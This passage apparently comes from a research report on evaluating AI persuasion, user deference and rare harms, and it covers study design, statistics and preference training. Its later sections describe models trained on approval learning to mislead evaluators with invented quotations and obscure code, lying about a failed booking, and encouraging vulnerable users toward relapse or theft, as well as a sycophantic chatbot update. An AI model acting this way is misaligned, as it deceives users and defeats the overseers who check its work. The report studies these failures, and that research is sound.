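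Both groups expected to do better with the AI on, and on average they did, although the researchers call the difference only descriptive, meaning that it appeared in this sample but wasn't firmly established. An online study with 95 people confirmed that the negative description did not lower expectations. The paper's title comes from one participant's remark that AI enhances our performance, so this AI would too.

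A placebo can also affect how people judge a chatbot's character. In *Influencing human-AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, participants all talked to the same conversational AI after reading that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. Those who came to see it as caring rated it as more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. This comparison groups people by the motives they perceived rather than the description they read, so it partly reflects who was willing to believe the description.

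When evaluators compare people who use an AI with people who don't, the difference they measure includes any placebo effect. If, in a hypothetical study, an AI tutor raises test scores by 5 points and a fake tutor raises them by 2, the AI's own contribution is 3 points. The same applies to questionnaires about trust and helpfulness, which may be even more sensitive to expectations than test scores.

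The negative description failed, which suggests that adding a sentence to the instructions may not be enough to remove the effect of users' expectations. It is unclear why it failed when the warnings about persuasion worked. Perhaps people find it easy to believe that "this chatbot has orders to persuade you", while "this system may harm your performance" contradicts what they think AI is for.

### When following a bad AI is rational

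Expectations also affect how researchers should interpret deference. Suppose a user is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and believes an AI is right on 95%. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, and that the experimenter has secretly made the AI wrong half the time.

| | What the user believes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| They disagree and the AI is right | 0.40 × 0.95 = 38% of questions | 0.40 × 0.50 = 20% |
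| They disagree and the user is right | 0.60 × 0.05 = 3% | 0.60 × 0.50 = 30% |
| Share of disagreements in which the AI is right | 38 ÷ 41 = 93% | 20 ÷ 50 = 40% |

The user therefore expects the AI to be right in about 93% of disagreements. A user who could identify the exceptions would follow it in exactly those 93%, but one who has no idea which they are should follow it every time, because overruling it in a random 7% would mostly mean rejecting right answers. More generally, a user does better to follow the AI on a yes-or-no question whenever it is more likely to be right than they are.

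Outside the laboratory, a user who is right 60% of the time alone can reach 95% accuracy by always following an AI that is right 95% of the time. In an experiment where the AI is right only half the time, the same habit lowers the user's accuracy to 50%, and the researchers record an over-reliance rate of 100%. The user did follow wrong advice, but "over-reliance" is an unfair description of their judgement, because their only mistake was believing that the AI was as good as usual. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, which put its users in much the same position.

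Suppose a user suspects from the start that there is a 10% chance the AI has been rigged to be right only half the time. A rigged AI gets 50% of its answers wrong and a good one gets 5% wrong, so a mistake is ten times as likely to come from a rigged AI as from a good one, before taking the user's initial suspicion into account. If the user learns that the AI's first answer was wrong, the chance that it is rigged rises from 10% to 53%. If the second is wrong too, it rises to 92%. The AI's expected accuracy is then about 54%, which is lower than the user's own, so the user should stop following it after these two mistakes.

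Without feedback, the user sees only how often they and the AI disagree. They would disagree with the good AI on 41% of questions and with the rigged one on 50%. Telling these rates apart reliably would take more than 200 questions, far more than most experiments ask.

Real users behave roughly as this calculation predicts. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5. On the first four, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, which the student felt unsure about, it always argued against the student's answer. The table shows how often students adopted the AI's answer to the fifth question. The two columns come from separate experiments, with 123 and 128 students.

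| AI's record on the first four questions | Students learned the right answers | No feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, the AI's record made no clear difference to whether students adopted its answer. In a third experiment, 420 students were randomly assigned to get feedback or not. At the end, the AI gave a wrong answer to a question that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence. Among students who had conversations with the AI, those with feedback switched to its wrong answer 67% of the time if it had always been right before, and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

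Not all of this deference was rational, though. In the first experiment, 61% of students still sided with an AI that they had just seen make four mistakes out of four. They felt unsure of their own answers, but by then they had good reason to think the AI's were no better. The AI could also argue its case, and in the third experiment, conversations persuaded people 42% of the time, compared with 17% for a one-line hint that gave only the answer.

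### Guessing the purpose and trusting the researchers

Participants have expectations about the study as well as the AI. People who guess a study's purpose may give the answers they think the researchers want, or they may refuse to change their answers to seem independent. Psychologists call the cues that lead to such behaviour *demand characteristics*.

The warnings about persuasion provide a rough test of whether people were mainly trying to please the researchers. If they were, telling them that the AI was meant to change their minds should have made them report larger changes. Instead, the change was slightly smaller in *Just the Facts* and half the size in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. This is good evidence against a wish to please the researchers as the main explanation for AI persuasion. It doesn't rule out smaller distortions, since people who weren't warned may have guessed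 the purpose anyway, and some who were warned may have resisted because they thought they should.

Participants may also assume that the researchers have checked the AI. A university or government institute has invited them to use it, an ethics board has presumably approved the study, and they may not expect researchers to pay people to use a faulty system. If so, their trust in the researchers would show up in the results as trust in AI.

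The closest evidence comes from a study by Jones and colleagues, in which students trusted an AI advisor from the start, even though the consent form had told them that the study involved some deception and the instructions said that the advisor might not always be correct. Even students who learned that the advisor had always been wrong rated honest error and deliberate misdirection as about equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7).

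Participants may have trusted chatbots in general, so this doesn't show that they thought someone had vetted the AI. Researchers could test for that belief directly and inexpensively by telling a random half of participants that nobody had checked the system's answers, then seeing whether that half followed the answers less than the others did. If so, laboratory studies would overstate deference to an unknown chatbot, though perhaps not to one from a well-known company, because users may assume that it has been tested too.

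### Crossing the label with the source

The most informative design varies the real author and the stated author separately. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* distinguishes this from two simpler designs, in which researchers either hide the source or disclose it truthfully. Here is an invented example, with the average change in belief in points:

| | Labelled "AI" | Labelled "human" |
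|---|---|---|
| Written by an AI | 12 | 14 |
| Written by a human | 6 | 9 |

The AI's text scores 6 points higher than the human's when both carry the AI label and 5 points higher when both carry the human label, an average of 5.5. The human label adds 2 points to the AI's text and 3 to the human's, an average of 2.5. A study that labelled both texts truthfully would compare 12 with 9 and find the AI's text ahead by only 3 points, because the effect of the labels would offset almost half of its advantage.

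Most of the label experiments use only AI-written text, so they can measure the effect of the label but not whether it would be the same for human writing. In a live conversation, the label also changes what the participant writes, and therefore what the AI writes back. Boissin and colleagues found that people who thought they were talking to an AI used a narrower vocabulary. Some of the effect of belief therefore comes from changes in the conversation's content, and no design can completely separate the effects of belief and content.

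Hiding the source is simpler, and Hackenburg and colleagues did this when they compared AI with debaters and canvassers, but participants can still guess it. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, participants in online debates recognised an AI opponent about three times out of four. Those who thought their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards its position. The experimenters had not assigned these beliefs, so perhaps losing the argument made people more likely to think their opponent was an AI. Experimenters who hide the source should at least ask participants who they thought they were talking to, bearing in mind that the outcome of the conversation may have influenced the answers.

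### Asking about expectations and letting users learn

Researchers can easily ask people what they expect before they use the AI. Costello, Pennycook and Rand combined three experiments in which a total of 2,594 people first rated their trust in AI on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of trust was associated with 2.1 more points of persuasion. The AI still reduced belief by 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, so most of its effect didn't depend on high trust.

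This approach has limits. People who trust AI differ from others in many ways, so trust may not have caused the 2.1 points. A general question about "AI technologies like ChatGPT" also doesn't measure more specific beliefs, such as whether this chatbot knows about vaccines or who is paying for it. Asking people how accurate they expect an AI to be may also prompt them to check its answers. Researchers can deal with that by asking only a random half of the participants.

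Letting users learn how accurate the AI is works better as a remedy in studies of deference, because users who overestimate its accuracy can look gullible even when they are acting rationally. Researchers can give feedback during practice questions or tell users that the AI is right half the time. If users still follow wrong advice as often as right advice, researchers can fairly conclude that the users are bad at telling the two apart.

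Instant feedback makes a study less realistic, since ordinary users rarely get feedback so quickly. Studies with it measure how well people can use an AI, while studies without it come closer to measuring how people use one in practice. Both are worth knowing, provided that studies without instant feedback don't give the AI an error rate that no user could have expected.

### Cover stories and their ethical cost

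Researchers can create some beliefs only by lying to participants. To convince people that Claude was human, Ballot and colleagues invented backstories, slowed down its replies, added occasional spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours. Even so, 87 people realised Claude was not human or had doubts, which caused the problem with exclusions. The deception also limited recruitment to people who had agreed in advance to take part in deceptive studies. Such people may be more suspicious than the public, or more relaxed about being fooled.

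As precautions, the researchers instructed the model to admit to being an AI if anyone asked, told everyone the truth at the end and let them withdraw their data. Jones and colleagues also warned students about deception beforehand and gave them the correct answer to every question afterwards. These steps matter more when the AI has argued for something false, since a participant who leaves early may never see the correction.

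Debriefing doesn't undo all the harm of deceiving participants. Someone who has confided in a trainee social worker and then learns that no such person existed has reason to feel used, and may be more suspicious in the next study they join. Deceiving participants is also awkward in this research because it is itself a form of the hidden influence being studied.

A cover story is justified when a study is about the belief itself, as it was for Tomaino and for Ballot and colleagues. In most other studies, researchers can truthfully tell participants that their partner may be a person or an AI, or that the AI may be unreliable, and withhold only which condition they are in.

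## Why rare errors and rare harms are hard to measure

An AI that is right 99% of the time gives researchers few chances to see what people do when it is wrong. Serious harm may also affect only a few users, and a model may manipulate people only in situations that a trial never creates. A small experiment can miss all of this, even if it handles its participants' expectations well.

### How many errors an experiment needs

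To estimate an over-reliance rate to within 10 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, researchers need people to meet this many wrong answers:

number of errors = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ 0.1²

Here *p* is the over-reliance rate. Researchers don't know it in advance, so they assume 50%, the value that requires the most data. The result is 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 96 errors. The rarer the AI's mistakes, the more questions people have to answer to encounter 96 of them.

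| AI's error rate | Trials needed | Trials for each of 100 participants |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 192 | 2 |
| 10% | 960 | 10 |
| 1% | 9,600 | 96 |
| 0.1% | 96,000 | 960 |

Real studies usually need more trials. Schemmer and colleagues' measure counts only questions that the person had answered correctly before seeing the advice. If people are right 70% of the time, 96 usable errors require about 137 errors in total, or 13,700 trials with an AI that is wrong 1% of the time. Comparing two groups takes even more. For an 80% chance of detecting that a warning cuts over-reliance from 50% to 40%, researchers need nearly 400 errors in each group, or nearly 80,000 trials altogether.

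Experimenters therefore tend to make the AI err more often. Shaw and Nave's chatbot and Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review AI were both wrong about half the time. Frequent errors make a study affordable, but the result is misleading if people's alertness depends on how often the AI errs.

### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists have studied this most thoroughly in visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage or tumours in scans. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when they appeared half the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time, and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time. Professionals also miss more when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, clinicians missed cancers among what appeared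 to be real patients, 1% of whom had the disease, but found the same cancers in a test where half the cases had it.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, either because they find them harder to recognise or because they become less willing to report them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these two explanations. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the 1.80 estimate.

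When errors are rare, it is often sensible to demand more evidence before objecting. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, about a quarter of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, so about three in five of their objections were justified. If only 1% of the ratings had been wrong and the experts had behaved the same way, about 4% of their objections would have been justified. People whose objections are nearly all false alarms will probably start objecting less, and will then miss more errors.

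Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Feedback probably made Shaw and Nave's participants more careful, but if the AI were wrong only 1% of the time, feedback would mostly reassure them. Ordinary chatbot users get little immediate feedback, so the shift may be smaller for them than for participants in many search experiments.

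### Monitoring reliable machines

Research on automation comes closer to supervising an AI. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* reports experiments in which 40 people operated a flight simulator while an automated system watched for malfunctions. For some, the system's reliability stayed constant at a high or low level, and for others it switched between the two every ten minutes. People were substantially worse at noticing the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant.

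Other studies varied the automation's reliability. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people detected more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than when they did the monitoring themselves. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects both experts and novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

A more accurate AI also gives people less reason to check. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if an employer pays only for accurate results, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI improves. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) found in a survey that some people check only when an answer looks suspicious. Checking this way fails when the only errors left are subtle.

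This suggests that experiments with unreliable AI underestimate how often people would follow a rare mistake. They also greatly exaggerate the total damage. Suppose people follow 60% of the wrong answers from an AI that is wrong half the time, and 90% of those from an AI that is wrong 1% of the time. The unreliable AI misleads them on 30 questions in every 100, and the reliable one on fewer than one. A study should report both the share of wrong answers people follow and the share of all questions on which they are misled, because a hospital needs to know how its doctors react to a mistake and how many patients are at risk.

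A better AI can still cause more total harm if people use it more. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI, while better screening halves its error rate. The number of harmful approvals rises by 50% (3 × 0.5 = 1.5).

### Recent tests with AI advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail one of the clearest experiments on wrong AI advice, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

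| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These very large drops occurred even though the AI was wrong in 30% of the later cases, often enough for an alert reader to notice. At a 1% error rate, each radiologist would have had to read about 1,200 mammograms to encounter 12 mistakes. The radiologists might have deferred even more to an AI that erred so rarely, but the experiment did not test this because it had no group with a lower error rate.

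In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 participants used an AI that was wrong 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and those who saw more errors were less willing to use it afterwards. Even 10% is a high error rate for a good chatbot on an easy question.

An error's visibility may matter as much as its frequency. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a hidden defect. They were often highly confident when they missed a hidden defect. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. Measuring only whether people checked the agent's work would have overstated how careful they were.

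### Harm to a few people

Persuasion trials have a similar problem, because an average can hide large effects on a few people. If a chatbot raises 1,000 people's belief in a conspiracy theory by an average of 1 point out of 100, it may have moved everyone by 1 point, or 20 people by 50 points and the rest not at all. Some of those 20 might cut off their families or stop taking their medication.

The average might not reveal any effect. Suppose people's ratings normally change between two surveys with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the control group also has 1,000 people. The average effect has a margin of error of about 1 point in both cases, so the confidence interval would run from roughly 0 to 2. But in the second case, if the researchers counted people who had moved by at least 40 points, they would find about 17 in the chatbot group and almost certainly none in the control group.

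If the harm is rarer still, a trial may contain no cases. If a share *r* of users suffer some harm, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* participants is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *r* × *n* is about 3. By the *rule of three*, statisticians who see no cases among *n* people can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*.

A trial of 3,000 people with no cases of serious harm is still consistent with a rate as high as 0.1%, or a million people among a billion users. If all 10,101 participants in Google DeepMind's experiments had been unharmed, the upper limit would be about 300,000 people in a billion. For the 76,000 participants in AISI's political experiments, it would be about 40,000.

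Even these limits are optimistic, because they hold only if participants resemble users and researchers notice every case. If follow-up surveys detect only half the cases, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ *n*. People in a mental health crisis are unlikely to sign up for a paid survey, and a ten-minute conversation can't reveal a harm that takes months to develop.

Some harms also happen without AI, so finding cases among chatbot users isn't enough to show that the chatbot caused them. If one person in 1,000 would have a breakdown during the study anyway, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that a chatbot doubles the risk.

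### Rare patterns in real conversations

There are far more real conversations than trial participants. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", where a conversation leaves someone holding false beliefs, making value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their values.

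A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the potential in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. A conversation counted as severe if, for example, the chatbot confirmed a user's delusions, or the user left moral judgements or personal decisions entirely to the chatbot. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written for them.

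| What the classifier found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs of severe vulnerability in the user | About 0.3% |

Sharma and colleagues estimate that about 0.076% of conversations have severe potential to distort beliefs, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Severe potential to distort values or actions was rarer, but still above 0.01%.

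The potential for disempowerment varied greatly by subject. It was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. An evaluation that sampled mostly programming questions would miss nearly all of these cases.

Chatbots most often distorted users' beliefs through sycophantic agreement, and rarely through outright fabrication. Users typically voiced a suspicion, such as that they were under surveillance, and the chatbot emphatically confirmed it. These conversations therefore don't give a rate of manipulation.

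User ratings were not a reliable way to find these conversations. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only where users had acted or made a judgement against their own values, probably because the signs of this often included regret.

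The rates are uncertain. Over 95% of the classifier's grades were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, where random guesses would pass about 63% of the time if all levels were equally common. Kucharski points out in *Small hallucinations, big problems* that false alarms are a more serious problem for rare events. If the classifier wrongly labelled 0.05% of harmless conversations as severe, about two thirds of the 0.076% labelled severe would be mistakes. The filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and many users who regret following advice never return to tell the chatbot.

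A rate per conversation also differs from a rate per person. If the risk were the same in every conversation, someone who had 200 a year would have about a 14% chance of at least one with severe potential to distort beliefs. If a few people account for most such conversations, almost everyone else's risk is close to zero. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so their data can't show which is the case. The data also can't show whether a user would have held the same delusion without Claude.

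### Forecasting rare behaviour

Developers would rather find rare behaviour before release, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do so from a small sample. A model may answer the same message differently each time, so a message that gets a safe answer once may get a dangerous one on the thousandth attempt. The researchers estimated the probability of a dangerous answer to each message and found that the highest probabilities in a sample of messages grow predictably with the sample's size.

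In an invented example, the riskiest 1% of messages each have at least a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest 0.1% at least a 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) chance. The exponent is multiplied by 0.75 when the group becomes ten times as rare, and the method assumes this factor stays the same for even rarer groups. The next exponents are −2.25 and about −1.69, so the riskiest message in 10,000 should have a chance of about 0.6%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 2%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the sample.

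The method was tested on behaviours such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. It used 900 messages to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer, but too imprecise to tell whether a harm will affect 1,000 people or 10,000.

The method would be harder to use for manipulation, which has no fixed wording. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a particular dangerous sentence or keyword. To measure manipulation, an LLM judge would have to label many answers to each message, and its mistakes could easily outnumber the real cases. The forecast also assumes that users will send the same kinds of messages as the testers did. A model that manipulates only people who mention a recent bereavement will look safe if no test message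 mentions one.

Another approach makes the rare behaviour common, then corrects the estimate to account for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, collected its harmful answers, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. If the altered model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to write each one, the original's rate is 0.2 ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The researchers could estimate rates of about this size from 500 answers. But each estimate covers only one message, so developers still have to know which messages to test.

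OpenAI deals with that problem by using real messages. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with earlier models, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. They used these replies to predict the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the predictions with the rates after release. Where a rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

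The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones, but the worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, when the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times higher. Overall, the method did not predict GPT-5.4's rates significantly better than assuming they would be the same as the previous model's. It could detect new kinds of misbehaviour only at rates above about 0.003%. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that low takes about 100,000 conversations without a case. The method also generates only the next reply, so it can show that a model would flatter a lonely user, but not what the user would do after a month of flattery.

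### Remedies and their limits

Planted errors are the only practical way to study deference to a very accurate AI, but researchers can plant fewer of them. If 96 people each answer 20 questions and the AI is wrong only on the last, the study needs 1,920 trials instead of 9,600, and everyone sees the error after 19 correct answers. That is a poor substitute for months of experience with an AI, though. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, so it would be better to reuse mistakes the AI has actually made.

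One error per person can be enough for a useful comparison. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed that an AI had given it. In real work, planting errors is dangerous unless someone reliably removes them before they reach a pupil or patient. Planted errors may also fail to keep people alert. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that breast screening with inserted test cases detected cancers no better than having two people read each scan.

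Researchers can study harm that affects only a few people by recruiting more of those most at risk. For example, a model might manipulate half of all severely vulnerable users and nobody else. If about one conversation in 300 involves such a user, 1,000 random conversations will contain one or two cases of manipulation on average, and about a fifth of such samples will contain none. A sample of 100 conversations with severely vulnerable users will contain about 50 cases.

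Oversampling vulnerable users gives researchers much less information about users as a whole. Suppose a trial finds harm in 20 of 1,000 vulnerable participants and in none of 1,000 others. If one user in 300 is vulnerable, that group adds only about 0.007 percentage points to the overall rate (2% ÷ 300), but by the rule of three, the rate among everyone else could still be as high as 0.3%. The ethical problem is more serious, because the method deliberately exposes the people most likely to be hurt. A defensible trial would give people who already use a chatbot either the ordinary version or one with extra safeguards, with clinicians monitoring them for harm, but it could not instruct a model to manipulate them.

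Every persuasion trial should report the whole distribution of changes, since doing so takes almost no extra work and exposes nobody to new risks. Researchers should choose the threshold for a "large" change in advance, so they can't pick whichever gives the most striking result. They also need to compare the distribution with the control group's, since some people change their answers by 40 points through carelessness. But however the data are reported, they can't show a harm that none of the participants suffered.

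Analysing real conversations is the best way to find harms that nobody thought to test for, but it has no control group and intrudes on privacy. Sharma and colleagues limited the intrusion by having models summarise groups of similar conversations, which also makes their results harder for outsiders to check. Human checkers can also miss rare harms. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labelling data were more likely to miss a case when cases were rare. Combining several people's labels usually helped, but not when most individuals missed the case. For example, if each person independently misses 60% of cases, a majority vote of nine people misses 73%.

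Williams and colleagues found that predictions based on a public collection of chats were weaker but still informative, so outside researchers can do some of this work without a developer's permission.

Incident reports can describe the most serious harms, including suicides, which no trial could ethically risk causing. But they don't show how common those harms are, because fifty reports might represent nearly every case or one in a thousand. A surge in reports may only mean that a newspaper has covered the subject. Reports also leave out people who don't realise anything has gone wrong. In Sharma and colleagues' data, most users who had acted on distorted beliefs still held them. Reports are more useful for deciding what to test. If several families describe a chatbot encouraging a relative to stop taking medication, researchers can recreate the situation with simulated users and count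 how often the model encourages them to stop.

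## How evaluation can reward persuasive ability

Most evaluations of AI models are not meant to measure persuasion. People judge whether an answer is good, and developers use those judgements to train models and to decide which version to release. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the usual form of preference training, can make a model more persuasive without anyone intending it. In RLHF, raters score a model's answers, and a second model, called a *reward model*, learns to predict the scores. The developer then adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher predicted scores.

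The argument has three premises:

1. Raters approve answers that they believe are right.
2. An answer can win that belief by being right or by being convincing.
3. Training and model selection favour whatever raises approval.

If all three hold, training on approval will make a model's wrong answers more convincing whenever that is easier than getting more answers right, and the developer will see higher scores in either case.

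### Why being convincing can pay

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and raters accept 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Its approval score is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 30% = 72%. The developer then tries two changes. One makes the model more accurate, and the other makes its wrong answers more convincing. (The figures are invented.)

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers that raters accept | Approval | Share of approved answers that are wrong |
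|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 30% | 72% | 12.5% |
| More accurate | 75% | 30% | 75% | 10% |
| More convincing | 70% | 50% | 78% | 19% |

The convincing model scores higher, although it is no more accurate than the original and nearly a fifth of the answers that raters approve are now wrong. To reach 78% approval through accuracy alone, the developer would have to raise the share of right answers to 80%.

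In this example, each extra point of accuracy adds 0.6 points of approval (90% − 30%), while each extra point in the acceptance of wrong answers adds only 0.3, because only 30% of the answers are wrong. The convincing model still gets more approval because its acceptance rate for wrong answers rose by 20 points, while the accurate model's accuracy rose by 5. The argument therefore depends on how hard each kind of improvement is, which only experiments can establish.

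If a model is right 95% of the time, the same 20-point rise in the share of wrong answers that raters accept adds only 1 point of approval. The incentive to persuade raters should therefore be strongest on questions that the model often gets wrong, which are often hard for raters too. The problem also gets harder to correct as raters accept more wrong answers, because improving accuracy then raises approval less. Once raters accept half of the wrong answers, an extra point of accuracy adds only 0.4 points of approval instead of 0.6.

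### Models that learned to mislead raters

The clearest test with human raters comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It compared small models before and after preference training on two tasks for which the researchers knew the right answers.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators on both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

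| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings from the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general user preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a different mix of right and wrong answers. In the first row, the evaluators ended up worse than a coin flip.

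The trained reading model was better at inventing statistics and quotations that looked relevant. It also argued consistently for one answer, whereas the original sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators struggled to follow, so they relied on their own tests. One of its programs passed all three of an evaluator's tests but only 32.6% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.1% of the full set, but the evaluator rejected it because its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

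Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the results.

However, the design helped the models in two ways. Evaluators had three minutes to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, which is too little time to read it properly. In the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which the researchers chose because their evaluators tended to write simple tests. This gave the model no reason to learn anything beyond passing simple tests. The second row of the table is harder to dismiss, because its reward came from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares models' answers, and many developers use such data. On the time limit, Wen and colleagues point out that people who supply this kind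 of feedback often spend about a minute on it.

The programming data also bear on the first premise, because evaluators' approval reflected what they had managed to check. Their verdicts correlated more closely with whether a program passed the two simplest tests (0.59) than with whether it worked (0.49).

### Training on users' approval

Companies can also train models on feedback from users, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a chat window, which is free to collect. But a user's messages can reveal what that user wants to hear, whereas the model usually has little information about a hired rater.

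Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because they couldn't see the error and gave the lie good ratings. It also learned to encourage users who wanted to return to drugs or commit theft when those users rewarded encouragement.

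The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An evaluator who sampled 100 of these conversations at random would have about a 13% chance of missing those users entirely.

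Williams and colleagues programmed some of their simulated users to reward harmful encouragement, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging a relapse. It shows that if such people exist and the model can identify them, a small share of them is enough for it to learn the behavior. Such people plausibly exist, since real Claude users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than average.

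OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it completely three days later. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

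The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. That was an early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

OpenAI released the update after automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it gave more weight to the users' response. User approval was therefore used both to train the model and to judge whether the training had worked.

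Agreeing with people is different from persuading them, so this case supports a broader version of the first premise. Raters also approve of answers that please them, whether or not those answers change their beliefs.

### More persuasive and less accurate

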